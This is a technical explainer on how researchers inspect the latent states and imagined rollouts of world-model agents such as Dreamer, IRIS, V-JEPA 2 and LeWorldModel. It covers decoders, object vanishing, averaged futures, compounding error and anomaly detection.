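# Interpreting the latent states and imagined rollouts of world-model agents

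## What is inside a world-model agent, and what is there to inspect?

A world-model agent is a computer program that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses those predictions to learn or to choose its actions. It may play a video game, move a robot arm or steer a car. Most such agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives an observation (such as a camera image), takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its input into an action. The world model is a learned simulator in which the agent can practise. Without one, the agent can find out where an action leads only by taking it, which is slow in a game and expensive with a real robot.

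Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that some researchers use "world model" to mean an explicit model of an environment's dynamics, while others mean any predictive structure inside a large network. In the explicit sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define it by this function and leave open the form of the prediction, which may be pixels, object positions, or numbers with no assigned meaning.

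Many current models predict numbers of that last kind. A latent state is the vector, or set of vectors, in which a model summarises a present or predicted situation. An imagined rollout is a sequence of latent states that the model predicts step by step without new observations. A person cannot understand either without special tools. Some models also have a decoder, a network that turns a latent state into an observation such as an image, but decoding is optional in Wang and colleagues' definition.

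The idea took its modern form in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents inside a learned "dream" of their environment and then transferred the policies to the actual environment, as *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recounts. PlaNet (2019) planned in compact latent states, and its successor Dreamer (2020) learned a policy from imagined rollouts. MuZero combined learned dynamics with tree search and never reconstructed an observation. In 2022 IRIS used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to generate imagined Atari games, and Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations rather than pixels. The third version of Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap)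 reports that Dreamer 4 then learned to collect them purely from recorded play. The newest systems, including NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 (2026), are world action models, which are robot policies that generate future video, or its latent form, together with actions.

### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer is a convenient first case because each of its parts has its own equation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, set out the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model: it carries a memory from one time step to the next and adds a random draw at each step. Let $x_t$ be the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward, and $c_t$ a flag that is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. The model then has six components:

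| Equation | Component |
|---|---|
| $h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Sequence model |
| $z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Encoder |
| $\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Dynamics predictor |
| $\hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Reward predictor |
| $\hat c_t \sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Continue predictor |
| $\hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Decoder |

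The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", a hat marks a prediction, and $\phi$ stands for the trained weights. The memory $h_t$ depends only on earlier steps, and the encoder adds information from the current image as $z_t$, a set of discrete variables. The pair $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$ is Dreamer's latent state.

The encoder and the dynamics predictor produce the same kind of object from different information. The encoder computes $z_t$ with the observation in hand, while the dynamics predictor has to guess it from memory alone. Training pulls the guess towards the encoder's answer with the dynamics loss

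$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\Vert\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg (stop-gradient) holds the encoder fixed so that this loss updates only the predictor. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards the predictor so that its states become easier to predict. A model could make its states perfectly predictable by removing all information from them. To guard against this, the floor of 1 in the formula switches the loss off once the prediction is good enough.

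A third loss trains the decoder to rebuild the image and the other two heads to recover the reward and the continuation flag. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, explains that rebuilding the image forces the hidden state to carry information about the observation. The decoder therefore serves to shape the representation, and its images are a by-product that may omit information the state contains.

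Two more networks learn the behaviour. The actor, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the policy. The critic, $v_\psi(R_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the return, the sum of future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 74%. Rollouts in DreamerV3 last only 16 steps, so the critic has to estimate the rewards that come after them.

### A rollout in three steps

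Suppose Dreamer is learning to cross a maze and samples a stored image $x_0$ of a corridor for training. The encoder combines this image with the memory $h_0$ and draws $z_0$. The calculation uses no further observations.

1. The actor reads $(h_0, z_0)$ and draws an action $a_0$, perhaps "forward". The sequence model computes $h_1 = f_\phi(h_0, z_0, a_0)$, and the dynamics predictor draws $\hat z_1$ from $h_1$.
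2. The actor reads $(h_1, \hat z_1)$ and draws $a_1$. The sequence model computes $h_2 = f_\phi(h_1, \hat z_1, a_1)$, and the dynamics predictor draws $\hat z_2$.
3. The actor reads $(h_2, \hat z_2)$ and draws $a_2$, from which the model computes $h_3$ and $\hat z_3$ in the same way.

At each imagined state the reward and continue predictors add $\hat r_t$ and $\hat c_t$, and the critic adds a value $v_t$. Dreamer then works backwards from the end to score the rollout:

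$$R_3 = v_3, \qquad R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big] \quad \text{for } t = 2, 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the score relies on the rollout rather than the critic's value estimate. If the continue predictor outputs 0 at step 2, predicting that the episode ends there, the bracketed term becomes zero and $R_2$ equals $\hat r_2$. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that score better than expected.

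None of this uses the decoder. An inspector can feed it $(h_3, \hat z_3)$ and get a picture of the predicted corridor, but no other part of Dreamer takes that picture as input, and deleting the decoder after training would not change any state, action or score. Hafner and colleagues published such pictures. They gave the model five images and the full list of actions from an unseen video, and decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames. Each $\hat z_t$ is a random draw, so a second run from the same corridor can produce a different future, and a single decoded rollout may not be typical of what the model predicts.

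### Four families of model

PlaNet and Dreamer are recurrent generative models with the same kind of state, but PlaNet has no actor and finds its actions by searching over imagined sequences.

In the second family, which generates tokens or whole images, the agent can depend on the images to work. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), consists of two networks. An autoencoder turns each frame into a handful of tokens from a learned vocabulary, and a transformer predicts the next tokens much as a language model predicts words. With the equivalent of two hours of play, IRIS beat humans on 10 of 26 Atari games. Its policy takes images as input, so its rollouts have to be decoded back into pixels (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Δ-IRIS, a faster successor described in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware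 Tokenization* (2024), needs its decoder even to get from one imagined frame to the next, because the decoder computes each frame from earlier frames, actions and predicted tokens. DIAMOND predicts the next image by diffusion, a method that starts from noise and removes it in stages, and its policy also works from images. The policies of these agents, unlike Dreamer's, learned from the generated images. Dreamer 4, despite its name, is built more like this second family, with a transformer-based video diffusion model in place of the recurrent one.

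Joint-embedding models drop pixel prediction altogether. The model encodes what it can see, predicts the encoding of what it cannot see, and measures the error between the two encodings. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their video model on more than a million hours of internet video with the objective

$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\ \big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \big\rVert_1 .$$

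Here $y$ is a video clip, $x$ is the same clip with patches removed, and $\Delta_y$ is a learned marker for where the gaps are. $E$ is the encoder and $P$ the predictor. Assran and colleagues argue for this objective because a model that predicts pixels has to try to predict unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, while a representation can keep the path of a moving object and leave those details out.

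The danger is collapse. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector makes prediction trivially easy and the representation worthless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by computing its targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder (the weights $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of $\theta$) and by passing no gradient through them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use an explicit penalty in their much smaller model, which has 15 million parameters:

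$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second projects a batch of latent vectors $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and tests, along each of them, whether the values follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails that test badly. (This $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, 0.1 by default, and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in Dreamer's scores.)

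V-JEPA 2 does not take actions as input. To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. V-JEPA 2-AC then used pictures of the goal to plan pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories. Neither model's training objective requires a decoder, so someone must train one afterwards to view the model's predictions as images.

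World action models are harder to sum up, because the name covers several designs. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, separate four:

- Some systems generate a video of the future and then work out the actions that would bring it about. An inspector can watch the video before the robot moves.
- Others pass internal features of a video model to the policy without finishing the video. Zhang and colleagues consider these features harder to inspect, and warn that they may not reveal whether the policy uses information about the future or merely something that correlates with the task.
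- Joint models generate video and actions together. DreamZero and LingBot-VA do this throughout control, according to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026).
- A last group predicts video only as a training exercise. Fast-WAM learns this way and then outputs actions alone.

This is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' own definition, which requires action and prediction to be coupled while the policy runs. We cannot tell from the label "world action model" whether a working robot produces a predicted future that we could inspect. For some systems, even knowing the model's name is not enough. *HWAM* (2026) describes Cosmos 3 as having separate modes for predicting what actions will cause, inferring actions, and generating video and actions jointly.

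### Imagination in training and at the moment of acting

Agents use rollouts in two ways. In training-time imagination, rollouts train a policy that later acts without consulting them. In decision-time planning, the agent chooses each action by comparing rollouts at the moment of acting. Reinforcement-learning researchers often call training-time imagination "background planning", as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

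Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND use imagined rollouts during training. In the real environment, Dreamer samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead" (Hafner et al.). PlaNet, MuZero, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC use rollouts to plan as they act. In LeWorldModel, the planner starts with random action sequences, rolls each one forward $H$ steps, and scores it by the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$ between the last predicted state and the encoding $z_g$ of a goal image. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again from a fresh observation, because prediction errors build up as rollouts get longer. TD-MPC2 combines the two uses. A learned policy proposes actions, and a planner improves on them by comparing rollouts.

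Planning at every step is slow, but *Reinforcement Learning* notes that it lets the same world model serve any reward function, whereas a policy trained in imagination is tied to the rewards it was trained on.

The distinction determines what an inspector can examine when the agent acts. A planner such as LeWorldModel has just computed many rollouts, including the rejected ones, and a person could compare them, whereas a trained Dreamer agent has computed none. Maes and colleagues write that agents like Dreamer no longer need the world model at test time. This is a little too strong for DreamerV3, because its actor takes $(h_t, z_t)$ as input, so the encoder and the sequence model must keep running. An inspector can therefore read the latent state while the agent acts, but must generate any rollouts from it separately. Experiments are needed to determine whether such rollouts help explain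 why the agent acted.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), the world action model Cosmos Policy uses its predictions to evaluate candidate actions while the robot runs, so it counts as a decision-time planner. DreamZero generates a future alongside its action, but that alone is not decision-time planning because it need not involve comparing futures.

### The outputs a person can read

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, a software library that gives all these models a common interface. Every model must supply functions to encode an observation, advance the state, set an initial state and sample a latent. It may also declare up to five heads, outputs whose meaning is fixed in advance: a decoded observation, a reward, a continuation flag, an action and a value. The first five rows below start from the paper's list of systems, and the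 other four apply the same headings to systems outside it.

| System | Picture | Reward | Continuation | Action | Value | Rollouts compared or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | yes | yes | no | no | no | while acting |
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in training |
| IRIS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in training |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | mainly while acting |
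| I-JEPA (still images) | no | no | no | no | no | neither |
| LeWorldModel | no | no | no | no | no | while acting |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | no | no | no | no | no | while acting |
| Cosmos Policy | yes | none described | none described | yes | yes | while acting |
| Fast-WAM | in training only | none described | none described | yes | none described | neither |

The IRIS row needs a caveat. Challagundla and colleagues list no actor or critic for IRIS, but their interface diagram shows both, and IRIS learns its policy with an actor-critic method.

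Even a model whose row is full of "no" produces something to measure. LeWorldModel's planner computes a distance to the goal for every candidate plan, which is easy to interpret even though the vectors behind it are not. For models with both an encoder and a dynamics predictor, WorldModelLens also computes a surprise score at each step. The score is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over latents, which takes the new observation into account, and the distribution the dynamics predictor computes from memory alone. Dreamer's dynamics loss reduces the same divergence during training. A high score means that the observation did not fit the prediction, but it doesn't show how they differed.

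The library can record any internal activation under a name and a time step, start an imagined rollout from any state, and replay a recorded episode with chosen activations overwritten. Leaving the recording points mounted but idle on I-JEPA raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, a small enough slowdown to leave them on in a running system. Recording everything took 1,360.4 milliseconds.

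Challagundla and colleagues used the library to test whether the image patches that I-JEPA's predictor attends to most are also the ones that most affect its prediction. Attention weights are convenient to inspect because the model already computes them. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. This is the library's only in-depth demonstration so far, and I-JEPA is not an agent. Some of the other adapters are re-implementations that do not load the published weights. The interface is good evidence of which outputs each design has, but it does not yet show that one analysis works equally well on all of them.

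Every model in the table has a latent state, whatever heads it lacks, and researchers have four main ways of getting at what is in it:

- Rendering passes a latent state through a decoder, either the model's own or a post-hoc decoder trained after the model is finished and frozen, and shows the result as a picture.
- Probing trains a small model to predict a known quantity, such as the position of a block, from frozen latent states.
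- A causal intervention changes a latent state on purpose and measures the effect on the model's predictions or the agent's actions.
- Translation trains another model, a verbaliser, to describe latent states in natural language.

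## What does a built-in decoder show, and what can it leave out?

Because Dreamer already has a decoder, an inspector can render a rollout without building anything new:

1. Run the agent up to the moment of interest and save its latent state.
2. Roll the model forward from that state, as in the maze example, with the actor choosing the actions.
3. Decode every predicted state into an image.
4. Return to the saved state and start again with new random draws.

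In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) rendered the "dreams" of a foraging agent trained with DreamerV2. The agent earns reward while it stands in a patch of apples. After $n$ steps there, the reward per step falls to $30e^{-0.01n}$, and the patch's colour fades in proportion. DreamerV2 imagined 15 steps at a time during training. To inspect the dreams, Fonseca and colleagues started from one observation, ran the model for 50 steps and decoded the predicted states. The dreams kept the layout of the scene and showed the patch changing colour.

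The fading is useful to check because the formula gives the right answer. Over 50 steps in a patch, the colour should drop to $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of its starting strength. The published frames, which are the first and last of sampled dreams, show that the model still produces a recognisable patch at step 50, but not whether it faded at the right rate.

A render also depends on which policy chooses the actions. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents, froze their world models and let a separately trained controller play inside each one. The rollouts had looked consistent under the agents' own policies, but under the outside controller the ball disappeared in DreamerV3, the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND, and the ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus. This is probably because an agent's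 own policy stays close to the situations most common in its world model's training data. Rendering only the agent's own choices may therefore show the model at its best. The outside controller is a harsh test, though, because it plays from the generated images and can't see the ball once it vanishes.

### Small objects

Suppose the true image is black except for a white ball two pixels wide and two pixels high, with values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 64-by-64 colour image has $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ values, and the ball takes up $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ of them. A decoder that leaves out the ball gets those 12 values wrong by 1 each, for a total squared error of 12. Compare a decoder that keeps the ball but gets every value in the image wrong by a small amount $e$. The two errors cost the same when

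$$12{,}288\,e^2 = 12, \qquad e = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1024}} = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03.$$

That is about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, a slight change of shade. Both pictures have the same loss, even though the first is useless for playing Pong and the second is nearly perfect.

Drawing the ball in the wrong place carries an even larger penalty of 24, with 12 for the missing ball and 12 for the false one. Leaving the ball out therefore has a lower average penalty than drawing it in its most likely position, unless that position has a better than even chance of being right.

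Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, named this failure "object vanishing" and measured its effect on an agent's scores. On a task in which a two-link arm must reach a small target, Dreamer averaged 8 points out of a possible 1,000, and their version trained without a decoder averaged 868. With a larger target, Dreamer averaged 947 and their version 905. Their version also differed from Dreamer in using randomly cropped training images, and without the cropping it scored only 11 on the small target.

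Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, offer a cleaner comparison. They replaced the reconstruction loss of DreamerV3, used no cropping, and shrank the important objects in five control tasks, in one case reducing a ball to a twelfth of its size. Their agent clearly beat DreamerV3 on these tasks, while on the standard versions it was merely competitive. (The two agents ran on different code, which could account for some of the gap.)

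Low scores are indirect evidence, but several groups have also seen objects go missing in decoded images. *Drama* (2024) shows rollouts of *Breakout* that frequently omit the ball, while the same model does well in *Pong*, which has a similar ball but no multicoloured bricks. Busy backgrounds make such losses worse. *MuDreamer* put driving videos behind simulated robots to study how DreamerV3 loses the parts of the image that matter. Objects can also disappear when the model isn't predicting anything. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), an earlier version of NVIDIA's Cosmos lost a ball while reconstructing frames in which the ball was still visible. The suspected cause is the ball's small size, though this is speculative.

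A decoder can also add details that were not in the original scene. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the Dreamer 4 design, on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks and games. They describe how such a model can redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but with walls from a maze in the training data. A viewer who had not seen the original maze would have no reason to doubt the picture.

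The obvious remedy is to give the object more weight in the loss. Lu and colleagues used segmentation software to mark the ball in each training frame and added the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - \hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)},$$

where $m_p$ is 1 for values inside the ball and 0 elsewhere. This is the average error over the ball, so the ball's size no longer matters. For DreamerV3 they multiplied the term by the number of values in the image, to match its summed image loss, and by a weight of 0.1. Losing the ball in the example above then costs $12 + 0.1 \times 12{,}288 \approx 1{,}241$ instead of 12, about a hundred times as much.

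With this loss, the ball stayed visible in DreamerV3's rollouts and bounced off the paddle. A new policy trained only on the generated images scored −13.4 in real *Pong*, up from −19.2, on a scale from −21 to 21. The loss's weight must be chosen carefully, because values of 0.01 and 1 both lowered the score to −21. The mask covers only the true ball, so the loss adds no penalty for drawing a second, imaginary one. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

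*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) modifies DreamerV3 to learn an attention map, dim the rest of the image before encoding it, and reconstruct only what remains. It beat DreamerV3 on tasks with distracting backgrounds. The map shows which parts of the image the model attended to, but the decoded image leaves out everything else by design. The model computes each map from the previous latent state, before the new image arrives, so an object that suddenly appears in a dimmed region could be missing from both the decoded image and the latent state.

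### Several possible futures

Now suppose the ball will go left or right with equal probability, and the latent state does not determine which. The image with the lowest expected squared error shows two half-bright balls, one on each side, even though this can't happen. Its expected error is 6, compared with 12 for drawing either one ball at full brightness or no ball.

Dreamer draws its states at random, so one rollout can go left and another right. This reduces the problem only if the distribution can represent both paths separately. DreamerV3's discrete variables can do this, but the first Dreamer drew its states from a bell curve, which has a single peak. Wong (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* that a bell curve can average a left path and a right path into an impossible middle one.

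Wong tested a remedy for averaged futures in a game of tag in which three predators switch at random between chasing the agent and cutting it off. The baseline agent imagined with one bell-curve state at a time, while the new agent carried two competing states forward in parallel. In this small experiment, the new agent did better in four of five runs, and the average score improved slightly, from −9.21 to −8.79, where 0 is perfect. The baseline agent tended to freeze when a predator changed strategy, which Wong takes as a sign that it was averaging possible futures, although other faults could make an agent hesitate.

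Each rollout shows only one future, even if the model can represent both. The standard answer is to draw more samples, as Micheli and colleagues did when they generated many continuations of the same Atari scene with IRIS. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a future, then $n$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 90% chance of seeing a future with a probability of 10%, an inspector needs 22 rollouts, and for a future with a probability of 1%, 230. More samples will not reveal a future to which the model assigns zero probability.

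Wong's results suggest that it is risky to examine only the most interesting rollouts, such as those with the highest predicted value. Two further versions of the agent, which kept only the more promising rollouts, scored −26.84 and −53.78. Wong blames the critic, which can overrate unrealistic futures early in training, so that the pruning keeps them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planners can likewise exploit a model's errors and favour plans that would never succeed in reality. The rollout behind a planner's chosen action is therefore more likely than a random one to contain an error that raises its predicted value.

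### Long rollouts

Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, and a single step multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1),$$

which grows at the rate given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound is 0.32 after 15 steps and 11.6 after 50, the two lengths in the foraging study. With $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds 0.1, because each step shrinks the errors of earlier ones. These are worst cases, and they show why the same model may be reliable for a long time in one environment and only briefly in another.

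*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models over increasing horizons. The error of one, MoSim, started low and then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that robot-arm rollouts from a LeWorldModel-style model departed substantially from the truth in several cases from step 50 onwards. A new training scheme reduced the drift.

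Drift can be hard for inspectors to notice because bad rollouts can look plausible. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues that "compounding error" is too vague a diagnosis because it does not specify which features of a rollout deteriorate. It proposes that positions and speeds may look right while the effects of mass, friction and contact do not. Large video models fail in a similar way. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Seedance 2.5 showed a ball passing through a hole half its width, and Gemini Omni Flash lost one of seven pool balls after a collision in an otherwise plausible scene. Image quality is also a poor indicator of whether a prediction is accurate. *HaWMPO* (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgements of 50 short robot predictions, and a score based on image quality alone did much worse than scores that compared the prediction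 with the observed frames.

The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the most common remedy is to keep rollouts short. This helps with training but does little for an inspector worried about an accident far in the future. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a short rollout can be useful without showing whether a long-term safety condition holds.

### Information that never reaches the picture

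The latent state may still encode a ball that is missing from the decoded image. Dreamer's reward predictor takes the same latent state as input as its decoder does, and in *Pong* the ball's position determines who scores. Training can therefore preserve that position in the latent state because it helps predict reward, even if it barely affects the image loss.

*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) shows how much one predicted state can hold. Its navigation model predicts a latent state 0.4 seconds ahead, and separate decoders recovered free space, depth and the layout of objects from it. Decoded occupancy (which parts of the space are filled) had a 34.81% overlap with the truth, compared with 29.79% for the best of four pretrained image encoders, even though those encoders were given the real future frame. The model was not trained to predict occupancy. It is not a Dreamer agent,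 so the result does not measure how much Dreamer's own decoder omits, but it does show that a single readout can miss a good deal. Checking whether the state contains a particular fact requires a probe.

### Comparing the picture with what happens next

An inspector who waits can check a render against the real outcome. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, did this continuously with trained DreamerV3 agents. At every time step they imagined 16 steps ahead, decoded the predictions, and later computed the average gap

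$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \lvert \hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert.$$

When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot's elbow, the gap rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. It also jumped when they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick. Noise in the average hid some changes, although individual measurements often still showed them. They stress that the gap shows only that something unexpected happened, not why it happened or whether it is dangerous.

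Like the training loss, an error averaged over a whole image can hide the loss of a small object. The vanished ball in the earlier example raises the mean absolute error by only $12/12{,}288$, or about 0.001. An error map like the one Domberg and Schildbach drew for a lunar-lander game would show the missing ball as a bright spot. Their rollouts used actions that the policy chose inside the imagined future, so a gap between the imagined and real images can also arise because the real agent acted differently. Replaying the real agent's actions in the rollout removes this ambiguity.

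The comparison can begin with the present frame, before the model predicts anything. If the decoded image of the present already lacks the ball, the fault lies in the encoder or the decoder. If the ball is there at first and disappears later, the dynamics predictor is more likely at fault. A model may also ignore the actions it is given and still produce a plausible video, which a single comparison could easily miss. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions between rollouts. If the prediction error hardly changes, the actions had little effect.

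| Fault | Does comparison with later frames reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Missing or invented object | Yes, if the inspector looks at each region and not just the average |
| Averaged futures | Often, as a blur or an in-between position that never occurs |
| Missing alternatives | Only over many similar starts, and rarely for unlikely events |
| Ignored actions | Only if the actions vary |
| Growing error | Yes, by plotting the error for each step ahead |
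| Information in the state that the decoder does not draw | No |

An agent needs to catch a false prediction before acting on it, a problem that *MEND* (2026) raises for models that predict in latent space. Its detector looks for errors before the true future arrives and scores up to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hansen and Wang use simpler warning signs. They decode a predicted state, encode the resulting image again and measure how far the new state is from the old one. They also repeat the same prediction with fresh noise and measure how much the results differ. Fast motion inflates both scores, so they divide each score by the amount of movement. Across 9,000 unseen clips, both scores rose with the actual error.

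An inspector who waits for later frames can check only the agent's predictions for the action it took. If the agent turns left, those frames won't show whether its prediction for turning right was correct. In a simulator, the inspector can restore the saved state and try the other action, but this is rarely possible with a physical robot.

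## How can a model without a decoder be made to show its predictions?

To see what a joint-embedding model such as V-JEPA 2-AC predicts, an inspector has to add a post-hoc decoder:

1. Freeze the finished world model, so that nothing done afterwards can change its latent states.
2. Run its encoder $E$ on many real images $x$ and save the latents.
3. Train a decoder $D$ to turn each latent back into its image, usually by minimising the squared error $\lVert D(E(x)) - x \rVert_2^2$.
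4. Start a rollout and pass the predicted latents $\hat z$ through the same decoder.

The decoder can be small. *H-JEPA* (2026), a world model with several levels of latent state, uses 256 learned queries, one for each patch of a 16-by-16 grid. Each query retrieves information from a single latent vector, and a final layer turns the result into one patch of the picture. Unlike Dreamer's decoder, a post-hoc decoder does not shape the latent state, so it can only use the information the encoder kept.

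Step 4 assumes that predicted latents resemble encoded ones, because the decoder was trained only on the encoder's outputs. Training moves the predictor's outputs towards the encoder's, but they never match exactly, and the mismatch is likely to be worst when the future is uncertain. A predictor trained on squared error averages possible futures, much as a pixel decoder does, so when two futures are equally likely, it predicts the midpoint between their latents. That midpoint may not be the encoding of any real image, and the decoder's training doesn't determine what it should output there.

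One could instead train the decoder on predicted latents, paired with the frames that actually followed. This removes the mismatch but can hide the model's errors. If the predictor always puts a cup a centimetre too low, the decoder learns to draw it a centimetre higher, so the inspector never sees the mistake.

It is safer to keep the decoder from step 3 and use it twice, once on the predicted latent and once on the encoding of the real future frame $x$. The error in the predicted picture then splits into two parts:

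$$D(\hat z) - x = \underbrace{\big[D(E(x)) - x\big]}_{\text{encoding and decoding}} + \underbrace{\big[D(\hat z) - D(E(x))\big]}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) applies the same idea with a decoder that outputs physical quantities, such as angles, instead of pixels. It subtracts the decoder's error on the real next observation from its error on the predicted one. If those errors were 0.05 and 0.20, the excess would be 0.15, so three quarters of the total would be attributed to prediction. Some of that excess could still come from the decoder, which may incorrectly decode an unfamiliar latent that contains the right information.

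### An early decoder for still images

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent built a generative post-hoc decoder to find out what image encoders trained without labels retain of a photograph. This was the year before LeCun proposed the JEPA. Like the JEPA, those encoders have no built-in way to turn their representations back into pixels.

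Bordes and colleagues' decoder, RCDM, is a diffusion model that receives the encoder's representation as it removes noise. One layer compresses the representation from 2,048 numbers to 512, and each block of the diffusion network uses the result to rescale and shift its activations. Since diffusion starts from random noise, the same representation gives a different picture every time. Bordes and colleagues generated several pictures from each representation and took the representation to contain whatever stayed the same across them and to lack whatever varied.

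In a comparison of two layers of the same networks, pictures generated from the backbone, the main part of the network, kept the background, the colours and the size of the object. Pictures generated from the projector, a small network that sits on top during training and is normally discarded afterwards, kept the general content but not its setting. The choice of layer therefore changes what an inspector sees, even with the same input image and encoder.

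Bordes and colleagues also checked that the generated pictures matched the representations they were made from. They encoded each picture and ranked the original image among its nearest neighbours, using 50,000 validation samples. The original's average rank was 1.00 for one encoder and 1.01 for another. This is strong evidence that RCDM used the representation, but it is a lenient test of detail, because the original could rank first among thousands of unrelated photographs even if the generated picture were missing an object such as a cup. The same check would be much stricter for video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical.

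RCDM also produced interpretable pictures from points between the representations of two real images. This is helpful for exploring a representation, but it can mislead when decoding rollouts. An uncertain predictor can also output an in-between point, and a sharp picture would hide that the latent corresponds to no real scene.

### Decoders for robot world models

For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues chose a plainer decoder, a network that always produces the same image from the same latent. They trained it for 150,000 steps on the Droid collection of robot videos, with the squared error above, and then applied it unchanged to V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions. They kept it simple and had it decode each frame separately to make it more useful for interpreting rollouts. A decoder that processed a whole video at once could smooth over a jump between two predicted states.

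Assran and colleagues show three rows of pictures, which correspond to the terms of the equation: the real frames, the decoded encodings of those frames, and a decoded rollout that starts from the first frame and follows the robot's real actions. The decoded encodings already have a blurry background, which they attribute partly to the decoder's limited capacity. In the rollout, the arm moves and the shelf stays undisturbed, but by the last frame the cup is slightly too low, which they attribute to accumulated prediction error.

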